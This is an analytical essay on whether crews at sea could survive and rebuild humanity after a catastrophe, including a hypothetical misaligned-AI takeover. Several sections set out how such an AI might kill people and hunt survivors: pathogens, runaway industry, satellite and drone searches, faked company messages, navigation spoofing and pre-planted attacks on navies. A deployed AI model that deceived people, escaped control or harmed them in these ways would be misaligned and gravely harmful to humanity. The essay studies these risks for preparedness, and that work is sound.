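Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that the biological attack would work so well. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the scenario gives the leading AI vast new powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He suggests cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would be just enough to stop it, but the tenfold cut at the low end of Buterin's estimate would not.

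Buterin's defenses depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all their defenses at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. Consensus-1 has already captured governments and the media, so his reply works better for a world in which several AI systems of similar strength hold each other back. Many people on land would probably survive an attack in that world, so humanity's survival would not depend on crews at sea.

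The RAND Corporation's 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the AI would still have to reach isolated groups after releasing a pathogen. Meanwhile, the infrastructure it currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" for lack of people to run it. The researchers could not tell whether this made extinction likely, but they could not rule extinction out.

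Michael Vermeer, who led the work, says in Scientific American that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that aim, controlled key physical systems, could win people's help while hiding its actions, and could keep going without people. His team also found that industrial gases with a much stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable for centuries. A submarine crew might find cool water for a while but would have nowhere habitable to land.

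In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", as quoted in *Book Review*. According to the review, an AI would not leave people alone because it could put their matter and energy to other uses, and because they might set off nuclear weapons or build a rival superintelligence. The book illustrates this with a story in which solar cells darken the sky, crops fail and the oceans boil, according to The Spectator. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, explains that the story isn't a prediction and that many other paths would end the same way.

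Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought that an AI might ignore remote groups, since they would pose no threat unless they began to rebuild civilization. However, *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer on the website AISafety.info, argues that the AI's industry could keep growing until it had changed the Earth too much for people to live there, which could kill a crew even if the AI never looked for it.

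How soon that would happen depends on how fast the industry grew. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. An industry that started at 20 terawatts and doubled every year would match the sunlight in

$$\log_2\frac{120{,}000}{20}\approx 12.6\ \text{years}.$$

If that power came from fuel or nuclear fusion, the waste heat would warm the surface by very roughly 50 °C. Solar panels on Earth would add less heat but would take the light that crops need. At one doubling a month, the same growth would take about a year. Survivors might have years ashore before the damage became unbearable, but no crew could wait it out at sea, because it would keep getting worse.

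Ryan Greenblatt is less certain that everyone would die. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he calls "pretty low-effort" and very speculative, he guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He attributes about 15 percentage points of that 25% to industrial growth, about 5 to the takeover itself, and about 4 to AI systems that actively want to kill people.

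Greenblatt's main reason for hope is that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. Sparing them would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A very slight wish to keep people alive might therefore be enough, and he thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that an AI would have one. A reader who commented on the notes puts the chance that it would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. On either view, a crew's long-term survival depends more on what the AI wants than on how well the crew hides.

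Greenblatt also expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because its hold on power would be less secure. Such an AI may therefore have the strongest motive to hunt down crews but not be very good at finding them.

### Finding surface ships

Most large ships constantly broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), mainly to prevent collisions. International rules require AIS on all passenger ships and on cargo ships above a certain size. Shore stations pick up the signals near land, and satellites do so in mid-ocean. Anyone with a record of these signals would know roughly where most of the merchant fleet was when a catastrophe began.

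A crew can switch off its AIS transmitter, and many already do. Researchers at Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit, compared satellite radar images with AIS records and found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels and about a quarter of transport and energy vessels were missing from public tracking data. Switching off is poor protection, however, because radar can still detect the ship, as it did in this study. Radar works at night and through cloud, and a steel hull stands out against the sea.

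A radar satellite that images a strip 250 km wide and moves over the surface at 7 km per second would cover 1,750 square kilometers per second. It would need about 2.4 days of continuous imaging to cover the ocean's 361 million square kilometers once. Real satellites take much longer because they can't run their radar all the time and mostly image coasts. A ship traveling at 12 knots would be up to 530 km away a day later. To follow ships that had gone silent, an attacker would therefore need at least a few dozen satellites and working ground stations to receive the images.

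The earlier estimates imply that about 94,000 merchant and larger fishing vessels are at sea at any moment. People would struggle to sort that many radar echoes, but software already does this kind of work. Small wooden or fiberglass boats are much harder to see by radar, though they carry the least food. An AI that controlled the world's satellites could probably find nearly every large ship within weeks. If it lost the satellites, or the power to run their ground stations, it would have only its old records.

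### Is the ocean becoming transparent?

Finding submarines is much harder. Radar can't reach them underwater, so navies mostly listen for them. Sound that spreads equally in all directions weakens with the square of the distance. If engineers cut a submarine's noise to a hundredth, a microphone that could detect it from 50 km away can detect it only within 5 km, and so covers a hundredth of the area. Software that can pick out sounds four times fainter doubles the range and quadruples the area.

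Analysts who expect the ocean to become "transparent" think that detection will now improve faster than submarines can be made quieter. Cheap underwater drones can carry sensors to many more places. Other instruments are designed to detect the small magnetic disturbance caused by a steel hull, faint patterns left on the surface by a moving submarine, or the echo of a loud, low-pitched sound. AI can combine thousands of weak signals, too many for a human operator to compare. In 2020, a team at the Australian National University judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s, even if submarines used new ways to hide.

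Skeptics answer that software can't remove the sensors' physical limits. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector a thousand times more sensitive reaches only ten times farther. Waves usually hide whatever pattern a deep, slow submarine leaves on the surface. Submariners can also use AI to choose quieter routes and recognize the drones listening for them.

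False alarms would also hamper a search for submarines. The ocean covers about 3.6 million squares of 100 square kilometers each. A search that detects 99% of submarines but raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 empty squares would produce about 3,600 false alarms and 33 real detections. A second, independent check of each alarm would leave about four false ones. But many false alarms have lasting causes, such as wrecks or unusual rock, which would trigger the second check too.

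Past accidents support skeptics who doubt that AI could easily find submarines. In February 2009, the British ballistic-missile submarine HMS Vanguard and the French Triomphant collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had heard the other boat. Searchers took a year to find the Argentine submarine ARA San Juan after it sank in November 2017, although they knew roughly where to look and nobody was hiding it. Both cases came before the recent advances in AI. Still, the United States and Britain are building new ballistic-missile submarines to serve for decades, which would make little sense if their navies expected other countries to track the submarines easily.

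The size of the search matters at least as much as the quality of the sensors. If $N$ drones search at random, the chance that a submarine is still undetected after time $t$ is

$$P=e^{-NWvt/A},$$

where $W$ is the width of the strip that each drone searches, $v$ is its speed and $A$ is the area of the ocean. The table assumes that each drone detects any submarine within 5 km and moves at 10 km per hour. It uses the earlier estimate of 33 nuclear submarines at sea.

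| Drones searching | Average time to find a submarine | Chance a given submarine is undetected after 90 days | Chance at least one of 33 is undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 752 days | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 2,000 | 75 days | 30% | Almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 30 days | 5% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 15 days | 0.3% | 8% |
| 20,000 | 8 days | Under 0.001% | 0.02% |

With 2,000 drones, about ten of the 33 submarines would stay undetected until their food ran out, and with 20,000, almost certainly none would. The 5 km range is a guess. If it were 500 meters, the number of drones in every row would be ten times higher. A submarine that heard the drones coming could also move away.

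Even 5,000 such drones would be an enormous program for a navy today. In *AI 2027*, robot factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, so 20,000 would be less than a day's output, although a drone that can cross an ocean is harder to build than most robots. Naval analysts mostly disagree about what one country could do to another within a normal military budget. An AI with that much industry could make submarines detectable throughout the ocean even if the skeptics are right about the limits of every sensor.

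### What uncrewed vessels can do now

The largest network of machines in the open ocean is Argo, a scientific array of about 4,000 floats that drift with the currents, measure temperature and salinity, and surface roughly every ten days. On average, there is one float for about every 90,000 square kilometers, an area the size of Portugal. The floats don't search for submarines and can't steer toward one.

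Underwater gliders can steer, but they are slow. In 2009 a glider from Rutgers University became the first to cross the Atlantic, taking 221 days at an average of about 33 km a day. A submarine moving at 10 knots covers that daily distance in less than two hours. Larger uncrewed vessels are more capable. The US Navy's Orca, an uncrewed submarine about the size of a bus, has a planned range of 6,500 nautical miles. The American military research agency DARPA has also built Defiant, a surface ship with no room for a crew.

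Ukraine has sunk warships with small uncrewed boats, but it did so in the Black Sea, within reach of its own coast, with people choosing the targets. Defeating a submarine in deep water still takes specialized aircraft, ships or other submarines, nearly all of which have human crews. An AI that attacked with today's equipment would need many people to keep working for it. If it had already killed them, nobody would be left to refuel or repair its few long-range machines.

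Crews on surface ships are easier to reach than submarine crews. Merchant ships have no weapons, most travel at less than 20 knots, and they can't hide once found. Their best protection is their number. An attacker that could attack 100 ships a day would need more than two and a half years to attack all 94,000. Most crews would run out of food long before then, so the attacker would find it easier to wait for them at the shore.

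### Deceiving a crew

An AI might not need to reach a ship if it could persuade the crew to come into port. Merchant ships depend on offices ashore for their destinations, weather forecasts and port bookings. After months at sea, a crew that received a message from its company about a safe harbor with food would have strong reasons to believe it. AI can already imitate a familiar voice. If the crew asked other ships to confirm the message, the AI could fake their replies too.

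Ships also rely on satellites to know where they are. The signals are weak when they reach Earth, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or replace them with false ones. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, and ship-tracking analysts blamed interference with satellite navigation. A careful crew can check its position by radar, landmarks, water depth or the stars if someone aboard has kept up those skills.

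Submarines are less exposed. They navigate mainly with instruments that measure the boat's own movements, and need an outside position only occasionally to correct the errors that build up. Buterin refers to the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which a cyberattack disables nearly every warship except those without networked computers. A submarine on patrol is somewhat like the ships that were spared, but it still receives messages, and contractors load and update its software in port. An AI that had worked inside a navy for two years, as in *AI 2027*, could have prepared the attack before the boat sailed.

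Coded messages protect a submarine against orders forged by an outsider, but not against an AI that controls the headquarters sending the real ones. An order to return early would be routine, and a crew that radioed back to question it would risk giving away its position. A commander who noticed that civilian radio and shipping had gone silent might become suspicious, but the crew would still need a harbor.

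### The argument from waiting

An attacker that controls the coasts doesn't need to find crews at sea, because nearly every crew has to land or find supplies within months. It can watch the places where they might come ashore. This is a stronger argument for overkill than the claim that drones would find every submarine, because it doesn't depend on how easily submarines can be detected. It holds only if the attacker keeps operating for longer than the crews can wait and controls every coast where they might land.

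The first assumption fails if the AI depends on people. Coal and gas power stations would stop within days or weeks if nobody delivered fuel. A data center with its own solar panels and batteries could run longer, but nobody would replace its broken parts. The next table shows what share of ballistic-missile submarines and ocean-going cargo ships would still have food when the machines stopped, using the earlier assumptions about how much food they carry.

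| Machines stop after | Submarines, full rations | Submarines, 60% rations | Cargo ships, 60% rations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 80% | 96% | 90% |
| 60 days | 40% | 72% | 30% |
| 90 days | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| 120 days | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| 150 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Turchin and Green's robot virus might well stop within two or three months, and many crews would outlast it. If the attack lasted half a year, only crews with unusual supplies would remain at sea, such as those on grain ships, well-stocked fishing vessels or submarines loaded for a very long patrol.

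An AI could avoid this weakness by waiting to attack until it no longer needed people, and an AI capable of such patient planning would have little reason to attack sooner. Consensus-1 waits until robots can run the whole economy, and Vermeer lists the ability to survive without people among his four requirements. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online forum post, includes a version without superintelligence, in which an AI gains power in one country through persuasion, builds a large robotic infrastructure there, and only then attacks everyone else.

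Controlling every coast is harder than controlling every port. The world has at least 356,000 km of coastline, and a crew with a small boat can land on much of it. Placing one sensor every 10 km would take about 36,000 stations, each needing power, repairs and some way to respond. An AI that held only a few cities could not come close to doing this, but one that made a million robots a month might. A crew could also choose a remote island where nobody had lived and an attacker had no reason to build anything. It would be safest there if it stayed small and quiet, but rebuilding civilization would require it to grow and become easier to detect.

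If the AI controlled only some countries, crews could land in the others, but people would still be alive there, so the crews would make little difference to human survival. They would also make little difference if the AI won completely, unless it chose to spare them. They would matter most if an attack killed nearly everyone on land, including remote communities, and then broke down within a few months. That might happen if an AI released a pathogen before its machines could manage without people, or if a robot virus that nobody designed to last carried out the attack. An intelligent attacker would try to prevent such a breakdown, and a more capable one would be more likely to avoid it.

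### Missile submarines as a threat to the AI

Unlike every other refuge, ballistic-missile submarines can strike back. An American boat carries about 20 missiles with perhaps 90 nuclear warheads in total. Data centers, power stations, chip factories and ports are large, fixed targets, and most of their locations are public. A surviving crew might therefore seem able to defeat an AI that had killed everyone on land.

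Software is a poor target for missiles, though, because it can run in many places at once. Suppose an AI had copies in only 90 data centers, and one warhead aimed at each had a 90% chance of destroying it. The chance of destroying them all would be $0.9^{90}$, about 1 in 13,000, and on average nine would remain. Damage to power supplies and chip factories might hurt the AI more, since those take years to replace. But the AI might have missile defenses by then, as the two countries do in *AI 2027*. Explosions near cities could also kill human survivors and add smoke to the upper atmosphere, and a launch would give away the submarine's position.

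A crew would also need to know what to aim at. In peacetime, American missiles are normally aimed at the open ocean, and the crew would expect to receive real targets with its orders. The people authorized to give those orders might be dead, deceived or under the AI's influence. The British letters of last resort offer a way to act without a government, but the options they reportedly contain concern a nuclear attack by another country. A commander who suspected an AI attack would have to work out from a few radio signals whether the AI existed, where it was running, and whether humans still controlled the governments ashore.

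The same uncertainty could make the submarines dangerous to people. According to The Sociable, RAND considered whether an AI could cause a nuclear war by feeding leaders false technical data or by entering the chain of command. It found no plausible way for this to lead to extinction. A war could still kill billions, and submarine crews could be among those who fired the missiles.

Submarines might help most by deterring an AI from attacking. Buterin argues that an AI already in a powerful position would not risk that position on an attack with a high chance of even partial failure. Hidden submarines would raise that chance, so a cautious AI would want to track them, call them home or persuade governments to retire them before it attacked. In *AI 2027*, two AI systems propose a peace agreement that ends the arms buildup a year before the attack.

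A ballistic-missile submarine is harder to find than a cargo ship, but its weapons give an AI more reason to look for it. Turchin and Green propose removing the weapons from a submarine converted into a refuge, painting it yellow, and having it send out a sound signal so that navies would not mistake it for a warship. The submarine would then be less of a threat to an AI, but much easier to find. They would also give the crew a switch to turn the signal off.

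## Whether crews that came ashore could keep humanity going

If a catastrophe killed everyone on land and a vessel then reached a coast where it was safe to live, the people aboard would be the whole species. Baum and colleagues list a large enough founding population as one of the qualities of a good refuge. Most vessels lack this because they carry hardly any women.

### Women at sea

In 2024, 712 women served on American submarines, just under 5% of a force of more than 15,000, according to Navy Times' *Navy expects to have first female submarine commander by 2028* (2024). At that share, about 150 women are on the American submarines at sea at any moment. The navy doesn't spread them evenly, because it aims for at least 20% women in each mixed crew and has no plans to put women on its two oldest classes of attack submarine. Mixed crews may still have very few women. In about 2018, USS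 Texas had six in a crew of more than 130, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

Britain's first three female submariners qualified in 2014 (BBC, *First female submariners in Royal Navy's 110-year history*). The current number is secret because the defence ministry does not routinely disclose the strength of individual branches (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces*, 2025). Women made up 12.1% of Britain's regular forces in April 2026 (*UK armed forces biannual diversity statistics*, 2026), and the share on submarines is probably lower. Norway has had women on submarines since the 1980s, and France first sent women on a ballistic-missile patrol in about 2018. Russia's submarine crews have traditionally been all male.

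Merchant ships have even fewer women. The 2021 edition of the seafarer workforce report counted 24,059 women, or 1.28% of all seafarers. The 2026 edition, by BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping, found that the number had since grown, mainly among officers. If women made up 1.28% of cargo ship crews, about three-quarters of 20-person crews would have none. The true share of all-male crews is higher, since many female seafarers work on cruise ships. Age is less of a problem, because about 60% of ratings and 78% of junior officers are 40 or younger.

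Cruise ships and large warships can carry hundreds of women young enough to have children. Women make up about a fifth of the US Navy as a whole, so an aircraft carrier with 5,000 people might have 1,000 women, most of them young. On a cruise ship, perhaps half the passengers and a fifth of the crew are women, though many of the passengers are too old to have children. If one passenger in five is between 18 and 40, a ship with 3,000 passengers and 1,400 crew would have about 580 women who could have children.

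### Effective population size

Each child has one mother and one father, so women and men contribute equally to the next generation's genes, however unequal their numbers. With $N_m$ men and $N_f$ women, a group's effective population size is

$$N_e=\frac{4N_mN_f}{N_m+N_f}.$$

A crew of 130 men and ten women has an effective population size of $4\times130\times10/140$, or about 37. This means it would lose genetic variety about as fast as a group of 37 people with equal numbers of each sex.

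| Vessel | People aboard | Women who could have children | Effective size | Food after restocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine, 5% women | 140 | 7 | 27 | 90 days |
| Submarine, ten women | 140 | 10 | 37 | 90 days |
| Submarine, 20% women | 140 | 28 | 90 | 90 days |
| Cargo ship, one woman | 20 | 1 | 4 | 45–60 days |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft carrier | 5,000 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 60–90 days |
| Large cruise ship | 4,400 | 580 | 1,650 | About 10 days |

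The best-hidden crews are nearly all men, while cruise ships have plenty of women but would need a port within days. An aircraft carrier comes closest to having both numbers and endurance, and it has surgeons. But it is easy to find, and aircraft bring new people aboard who may carry an infection.

The effective size can never exceed four times the number of women, so extra men add almost nothing. Turchin and Green suggest a freezer of sperm and eggs, but the same limit applies. Sperm from a thousand donors would raise the effective size of a crew with ten women from 37 to just under 40. With 140 women aboard and no men, the same sperm would give about 490. Frozen eggs would add more genetic variety to a mostly male crew, but they require someone trained in in vitro fertilization, and the ten women would still have to carry the pregnancies.

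Even an effective population size of 37 is optimistic, because the formula holds only if each of the 130 men is equally likely to father any given child. If each woman had all her children with one partner, the effective size would be 20. The women might not want children, and a plan that depended on overriding their wishes would be monstrous and dangerous.

Pregnancy would probably have to wait until the crew landed, because carbon dioxide in the submarine's air could harm a fetus. When Britain opened its submarines to women, legal advisers concluded that the medical evidence justified excluding only pregnant women, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th December 2011* (2011). A few months' delay would make little difference to the final number of births.

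### How small a group could last

The minimum viable population is the smallest group with a good chance of lasting for many generations. Conservation biologists often use the 50/500 rule, which sets a minimum effective size of 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to adapt to change in the long term. In a group of effective size $N_e$, average inbreeding rises by about $1/(2N_e)$ per generation. At an effective size of 50 that is 1%, a rate animal breeders had found tolerable. At about 500, new mutations should replace genetic variety as fast as chance removes it.

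Turchin and Green cite a 2014 paper for this rule, but in it the biologists Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook argue that both numbers are too low and should be doubled, to 100 and 1,000. Ian Franklin, who had proposed the original numbers, replied with two colleagues that they were still valid. Both sides' numbers are effective population sizes. A settled community would also include children and old people, so it would need more members than either rule suggests.

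By any of these standards, a submarine crew with ten women is too small, but such a group would not necessarily die out within a few generations. At a constant effective size of 37, average inbreeding would take about five generations to reach the level found in the children of first cousins, and longer if the population grew. Turchin and Green report that the rate of birth defects among such children is 1.3 to 1.6 times the usual 3%. They also cite a doubling of infant mortality after repeated marriages between relatives in Pakistan, which they consider bad but survivable.

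A small colony could also die out by bad luck, if too few daughters grew up. The next table gives the chance that all the female lines eventually end, assuming that the number of daughters each woman raises to adulthood varies at random around an average (a Poisson distribution), independently of the other women.

| Average daughters raised per woman | Growth per year | 3 women | 10 women | 28 women |
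|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.2% | 74% | 37% | 6% |
| 1.2 | 0.7% | 32% | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| 2.3 | 3.1% | 0.3% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Ten women would be enough if the colony grew quickly, but not if it barely replaced itself. The table leaves out disasters that hit everyone at once, such as a failed harvest or an epidemic. A single settlement with a 1% chance of being destroyed each year would have a 39% chance of being destroyed within 50 years. If there were three settlements, each with the same risk but independent of the others, the chance of losing all three in that time would be 6%.

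Much of the disagreement about minimum numbers is over how much to allow for such disasters. The same problem arises in studies of crews for starships that would travel for many generations. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi (2018) found that 98 people could be enough if strict rules prevented relatives from having children together. Cameron Smith (2014) recommended at least 14,000, to preserve genetic variety even after a severe epidemic or accident.

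### What founder estimates measure

Turchin and Green think one submarine crew could be enough to rebuild civilization, though they don't think it would be certain to succeed. Their main evidence is that groups of around 70 people colonized Polynesia and the Americas. Beckstead quotes a similar claim by Jason Matheny, who wrote in 2007 that the populations of both regions began with fewer than 100 founders.

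The geneticist Jody Hey (2005) estimated the figure for the Americas by comparing DNA from Native American and Asian populations. From the variety they share, he calculated that the founding group had an effective size of about 70. The actual group could have been several times larger, since it would have included children, older people and adults who left no descendants.

Later estimates are higher. Kitchen, Miyamoto and Mulligan (2008) put the effective size of the group that expanded into the Americas at about 1,000 to 5,400, and Fagundes and colleagues (2018) put it at about 250. The estimates differ because researchers compare different stretches of DNA and make different assumptions about when the groups split and whether they later mixed.

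The Polynesian estimate of about 70 founders counted only women, because it came from a 1998 study of the Māori of New Zealand that used mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. With an equal number of men, there would have been about 140 founders. A 2005 study raised the number of women to roughly 170–230. An American submarine with seven women has a tenth of the number in the 1998 estimate.

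Even an exact founder count would not show how likely a group of that size is to survive, because modern DNA comes only from groups that left descendants. If 20 groups of 70 people had reached an empty coast and 19 had died out, modern DNA would still indicate 70 founders, although the success rate was 5%. The successful founders also differed from a random sample of people, because they came as families who already knew how to live off the land or had brought crops with them, and some may have stayed in contact with the people they left.

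### Pitcairn Island

In January 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship Bounty settled on Pitcairn, a small, isolated island in the South Pacific, with six Polynesian men, about 12 Polynesian women and a baby girl. A submarine crew of ten women and 130 men would have a similar number of women but far more men than Pitcairn's 15. The adults on Pitcairn had an effective population size of about 27.

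Many of the women had not chosen to come. Each mutineer took one as his partner, which left three women for the six Polynesian men, whom the mutineers treated as servants. When one mutineer's partner died in a fall, he took a woman from one of the Polynesian men, and a cycle of killings began. By the end of 1793, five mutineers and all six Polynesian men were dead. One of the four remaining mutineers learned to distill alcohol from a local root and later died in a fall, probably by suicide. Of the other three, two killed the third with an axe. One of the killers died of asthma in 1800, leaving John Adams as the only man. Within ten years, fellow settlers had killed 12 of the 15 men.

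The colony lasted because most of the women survived. Six mutineers left children, and none of the Polynesian men is known to have had any on the island. An American ship found about 35 people there in 1808. There were 193 by 1856, when the community moved to Norfolk Island because Pitcairn was running short of land and water. The population grew from the original 28 people by an average of about 3% a year over 66 years, including the years of killing. A few outsiders joined in the 1820s, but most of the growth came from births.

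Pitcairn therefore supports the view that a dozen women can found a lasting community, but its settlers had advantages that a submarine crew would lack. The island was warm and fertile, the settlers brought plants and livestock, and the Polynesians among them knew how to grow the local crops and make cloth from bark. Passing ships later supplied goods, and the British government provided a larger island when Pitcairn was full.

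The mutineers also found carved stone figures and the remains of temples. An earlier Polynesian community had lived on Pitcairn for centuries and then disappeared, as had another on nearby Henderson Island. Those people were better prepared for island life than any modern crew, and founder estimates do not account for this kind of failure.

The violence on Pitcairn is the most worrying part of the comparison. The island had five men for every four women, while a submarine with ten women would have 13 men for every woman. Unlike the mutineers, submariners are screened and trained to cooperate, but no crew has had to live indefinitely with that imbalance and without outside authority.

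### Where to land and what to eat

A crew would look for fresh water, a long growing season, good fishing and shelter for its vessel. It should also stay well away from nuclear power stations that nobody is cooling. Turchin and Green suggest preparing uninhabited islands with docks, supplies and fertile ground, and mention Kerguelen and South Georgia, both near Antarctica. Both are treeless and too cold for grain to ripen reliably, so a crew would do better on a warm coast with abandoned farms.

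What a crew found ashore would depend on the catastrophe. A pandemic could leave tools, libraries, orchards and full warehouses. A single silo with 10,000 tonnes of wheat would hold more than 140 people could eat before it spoiled. The crew would have a few years to learn farming, and could take seeds from shops and storehouses. After a nuclear war or asteroid impact, much of this might have burned, and the survivors on land would have eaten the remaining food before they died.

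Without such stores, a small packet of seeds would not save the crew. A group of 140 needs about 38 tonnes of wheat a year for its calories. If each hectare takes 150 kg of seed and yields 1 tonne, a reasonable result without fertilizer or machinery, a crew that started with 50 kg of seed and replanted everything would have successive harvests of about 0.3, 2.2, 15 and 99 tonnes. Only the fourth could feed everyone. To live on the first harvest and still have seed for the next, the crew would need almost 7 tonnes of seed, 44 hectares of cleared land, and other food until the harvest.

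Most crews would therefore have to live mainly by fishing and gathering at first. Their storerooms might hold a few things to plant, since dried beans and old potatoes can sprout, though canned and freeze-dried food can't. A grain ship would be far more useful, because crews could eat the cargo and much of it might still germinate, though the variety might not suit the local climate.

### Sailors, farmers and hunter-gatherers

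In a 2008 chapter on social collapse and extinction, the economist Robin Hanson argued that a very small group of survivors could not keep an industrial economy going because it would have too few people to fill all the specialist jobs. The survivors would have to live as hunter-gatherers or simple farmers. He therefore suggested filling refuges with people who already live that way, and rotating them to keep their skills fresh.

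By this standard, submarine crews are poorly suited. Few submariners have lived off the land, and a reactor operator's training is of little use once the reactor stops. Beckstead notes that isolated peoples already know how to survive without modern technology, so if even one such group outlived the catastrophe, it would probably be better placed than a crew. Among people at sea, fishing crews come closest to Hanson's ideal because they can find food, repair nets and handle small boats, but nearly all of them are men.

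Hanson's argument is strongest after a catastrophe that destroys what people have built. But on a coast full of abandoned, working machinery, sailors who can weld, wire a generator and repair a pump could be more useful than hunters. They could keep a water supply and a few tractors running for years while they learned to farm. Those skills would become less useful as fuel and spare parts ran out, so the crew's children would still need to learn a simpler way of life.

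### Keeping order and finding other crews

A captain's authority depends partly on a navy or company that can pay, promote and punish. Without one, the crew might obey for a while out of habit and because working together is safer. Even when the state is intact, military discipline does not always prevent abuse within a crew. The Royal Navy (2024) investigated 71 allegations about its submarine service between 2014 and 2020 and found evidence of misogyny and bullying at various ranks. In the early years of mixed-sex American crews, men secretly recorded women in showers and changing areas, according to Navy Times. The navies punished offenders in both cases, but after a collapse no outside authority could do so.

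Two shipwrecks in 1864 suggest how much cooperation can matter. The Grafton and the Invercauld were wrecked a few months apart on the same cold island south of New Zealand, and neither crew knew about the other. All five men from the Grafton survived for well over a year. They chose a leader by vote, built a cabin and taught each other in the evenings. The Invercauld's crew split up and left weaker men behind, and only three of the 19 who got ashore survived. Leadership was only part of the difference, because the Grafton's men had also saved more tools and food from their ship.

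Finding other crews would greatly improve the colony's chances. Two crews with ten women each would have an effective size of 74. If everyone on the American submarines at sea gathered in one place, the group of about 150 women and 3,000 men would have an effective size of about 570, just above the 500 in the 50/500 rule. Turchin and Green also consider grouping submarines, but warn that the crews could infect each other. Crews could first make contact by radio, then settle at opposite ends of an island and leave goods for each other until a long quarantine had passed.

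The crews could live in several small settlements, which would spread the risk of disaster, and still share most of their genetic variety. As a rule of thumb in population genetics, about one migrant per generation is enough to stop two groups from drifting far apart.

The most valuable meeting might be between a cruise ship and a grain ship. A cargo of 60,000 tonnes of wheat has enough calories to feed 4,400 people for 50 years. Even if nine-tenths of it spoiled, the rest would last five years, long enough to establish farms. The cruise ship would have to find the grain within days, and none of its thousands of passengers and crew could be carrying the disease.

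### A million people in 300 years

Turchin and Green expect that in the best case a colony would have several thousand people after 100 years and a million after almost 300. Starting from 100 founders, this requires annual growth of

$$\left(\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{100}\right)^{1/300}-1\approx 3.1\%.$$

At that rate the colony would have about 2,200 people after a century, so the two forecasts roughly agree. Reaching a million would take 465 years at 2% annual growth and 926 years at 1%.

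If a generation lasts 27 years, growth of 3.1% a year means each woman raises an average of 2.3 daughters to adulthood. With about as many sons, that is 4.7 children. If 95% of children survived to adulthood, each woman would need to give birth to 4.9. If only 70% survived, she would need 6.7, and if half died, 9.4. These are averages, so women who had no children would raise the number for the other women.

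Such growth is possible for a few generations. Pitcairn came close, and the Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America, grew by about 4% a year between 1880 and 1950. But the Hutterites had modern medicine for part of that time and could buy land and tools from their neighbors. No isolated group has kept up 3% a year for three centuries. The world's population grew by much less than 0.1% a year for most of history, and its growth rate peaked at only a little over 2% in the 1960s.

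A crew with ten women would also start from a smaller base than its size suggests, because the 120 or so men without partners could clear land and teach but wouldn't add to the next generation. Growing at the same rate from ten couples, the colony would take about 350 years to reach a million people. The shortage of women would delay a successful colony by about two generations, so the greater danger is that the colony would fail while it was small.

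Matheny, in the passage Beckstead quotes, was more cautious. He expected 100 people to take thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, a delay he called "a small setback compared to extinction". Reaching 8 billion in 2,000 years would require growth of only 0.9% a year, which is easier to believe, though it would still be remarkable without modern medicine.

Turchin and Green expect that even if a colony survived for 100 years, its founders would be dead by then and most of their equipment lost. They think a few thousand people could support only a primitive society, and that rebuilding a technological civilization would take at least several centuries. Without good schooling, later generations might be unable to read the books that the founders had saved.

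### Preparing crews in advance

Besides more women, seeds and practical books, Turchin and Green want refuge submarines to carry hunting rifles, fishing nets, tents, radios and solar chargers, along with knives and other tools to last until the survivors' descendants learn to work metal. They want physical books on history, technology and farming, and other cultural and scientific information in digital form. They also suggest that crews practice rebuilding on an island, and that a dedicated refuge combine a few older experts with a larger number of young women and men.

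No navy has announced that it is doing any of this to prepare for a global catastrophe. The US Navy is adding women for other reasons. It chose its 20% target partly because a study found that a group of about that size is less likely to be marginalized, according to Navy Times. It plans to have 39 mixed crews by 2033. In the 2024 fiscal year, women were 20.3% of new submarine officers but only 9.5% of new enlisted submariners. The main obstacle to going above 20% is a shortage of senior women, since the rules require a woman among the senior enlisted sailors in each mixed crew.

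If the target were met, a crew of 140 would include 28 women and have an effective population size of about 90, more than double that of a crew with ten women. Making crews half female, as Turchin and Green propose, would be much harder than they imply. The 14 American ballistic-missile submarines have two crews each, so at 155 people per crew, half-female crews would require about 2,170 women, three times as many as now serve on all American submarines.

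A few boxes of vegetable seeds and manuals would take up little room, although someone would have to replace the seeds every few years. A full first planting would need 7 tonnes of wheat, about a tenth of the weight of food a British ballistic-missile submarine carries. A navy could replace some of the flour and canned food with whole wheat grain, which the crew could eat on an ordinary patrol or plant after a catastrophe.
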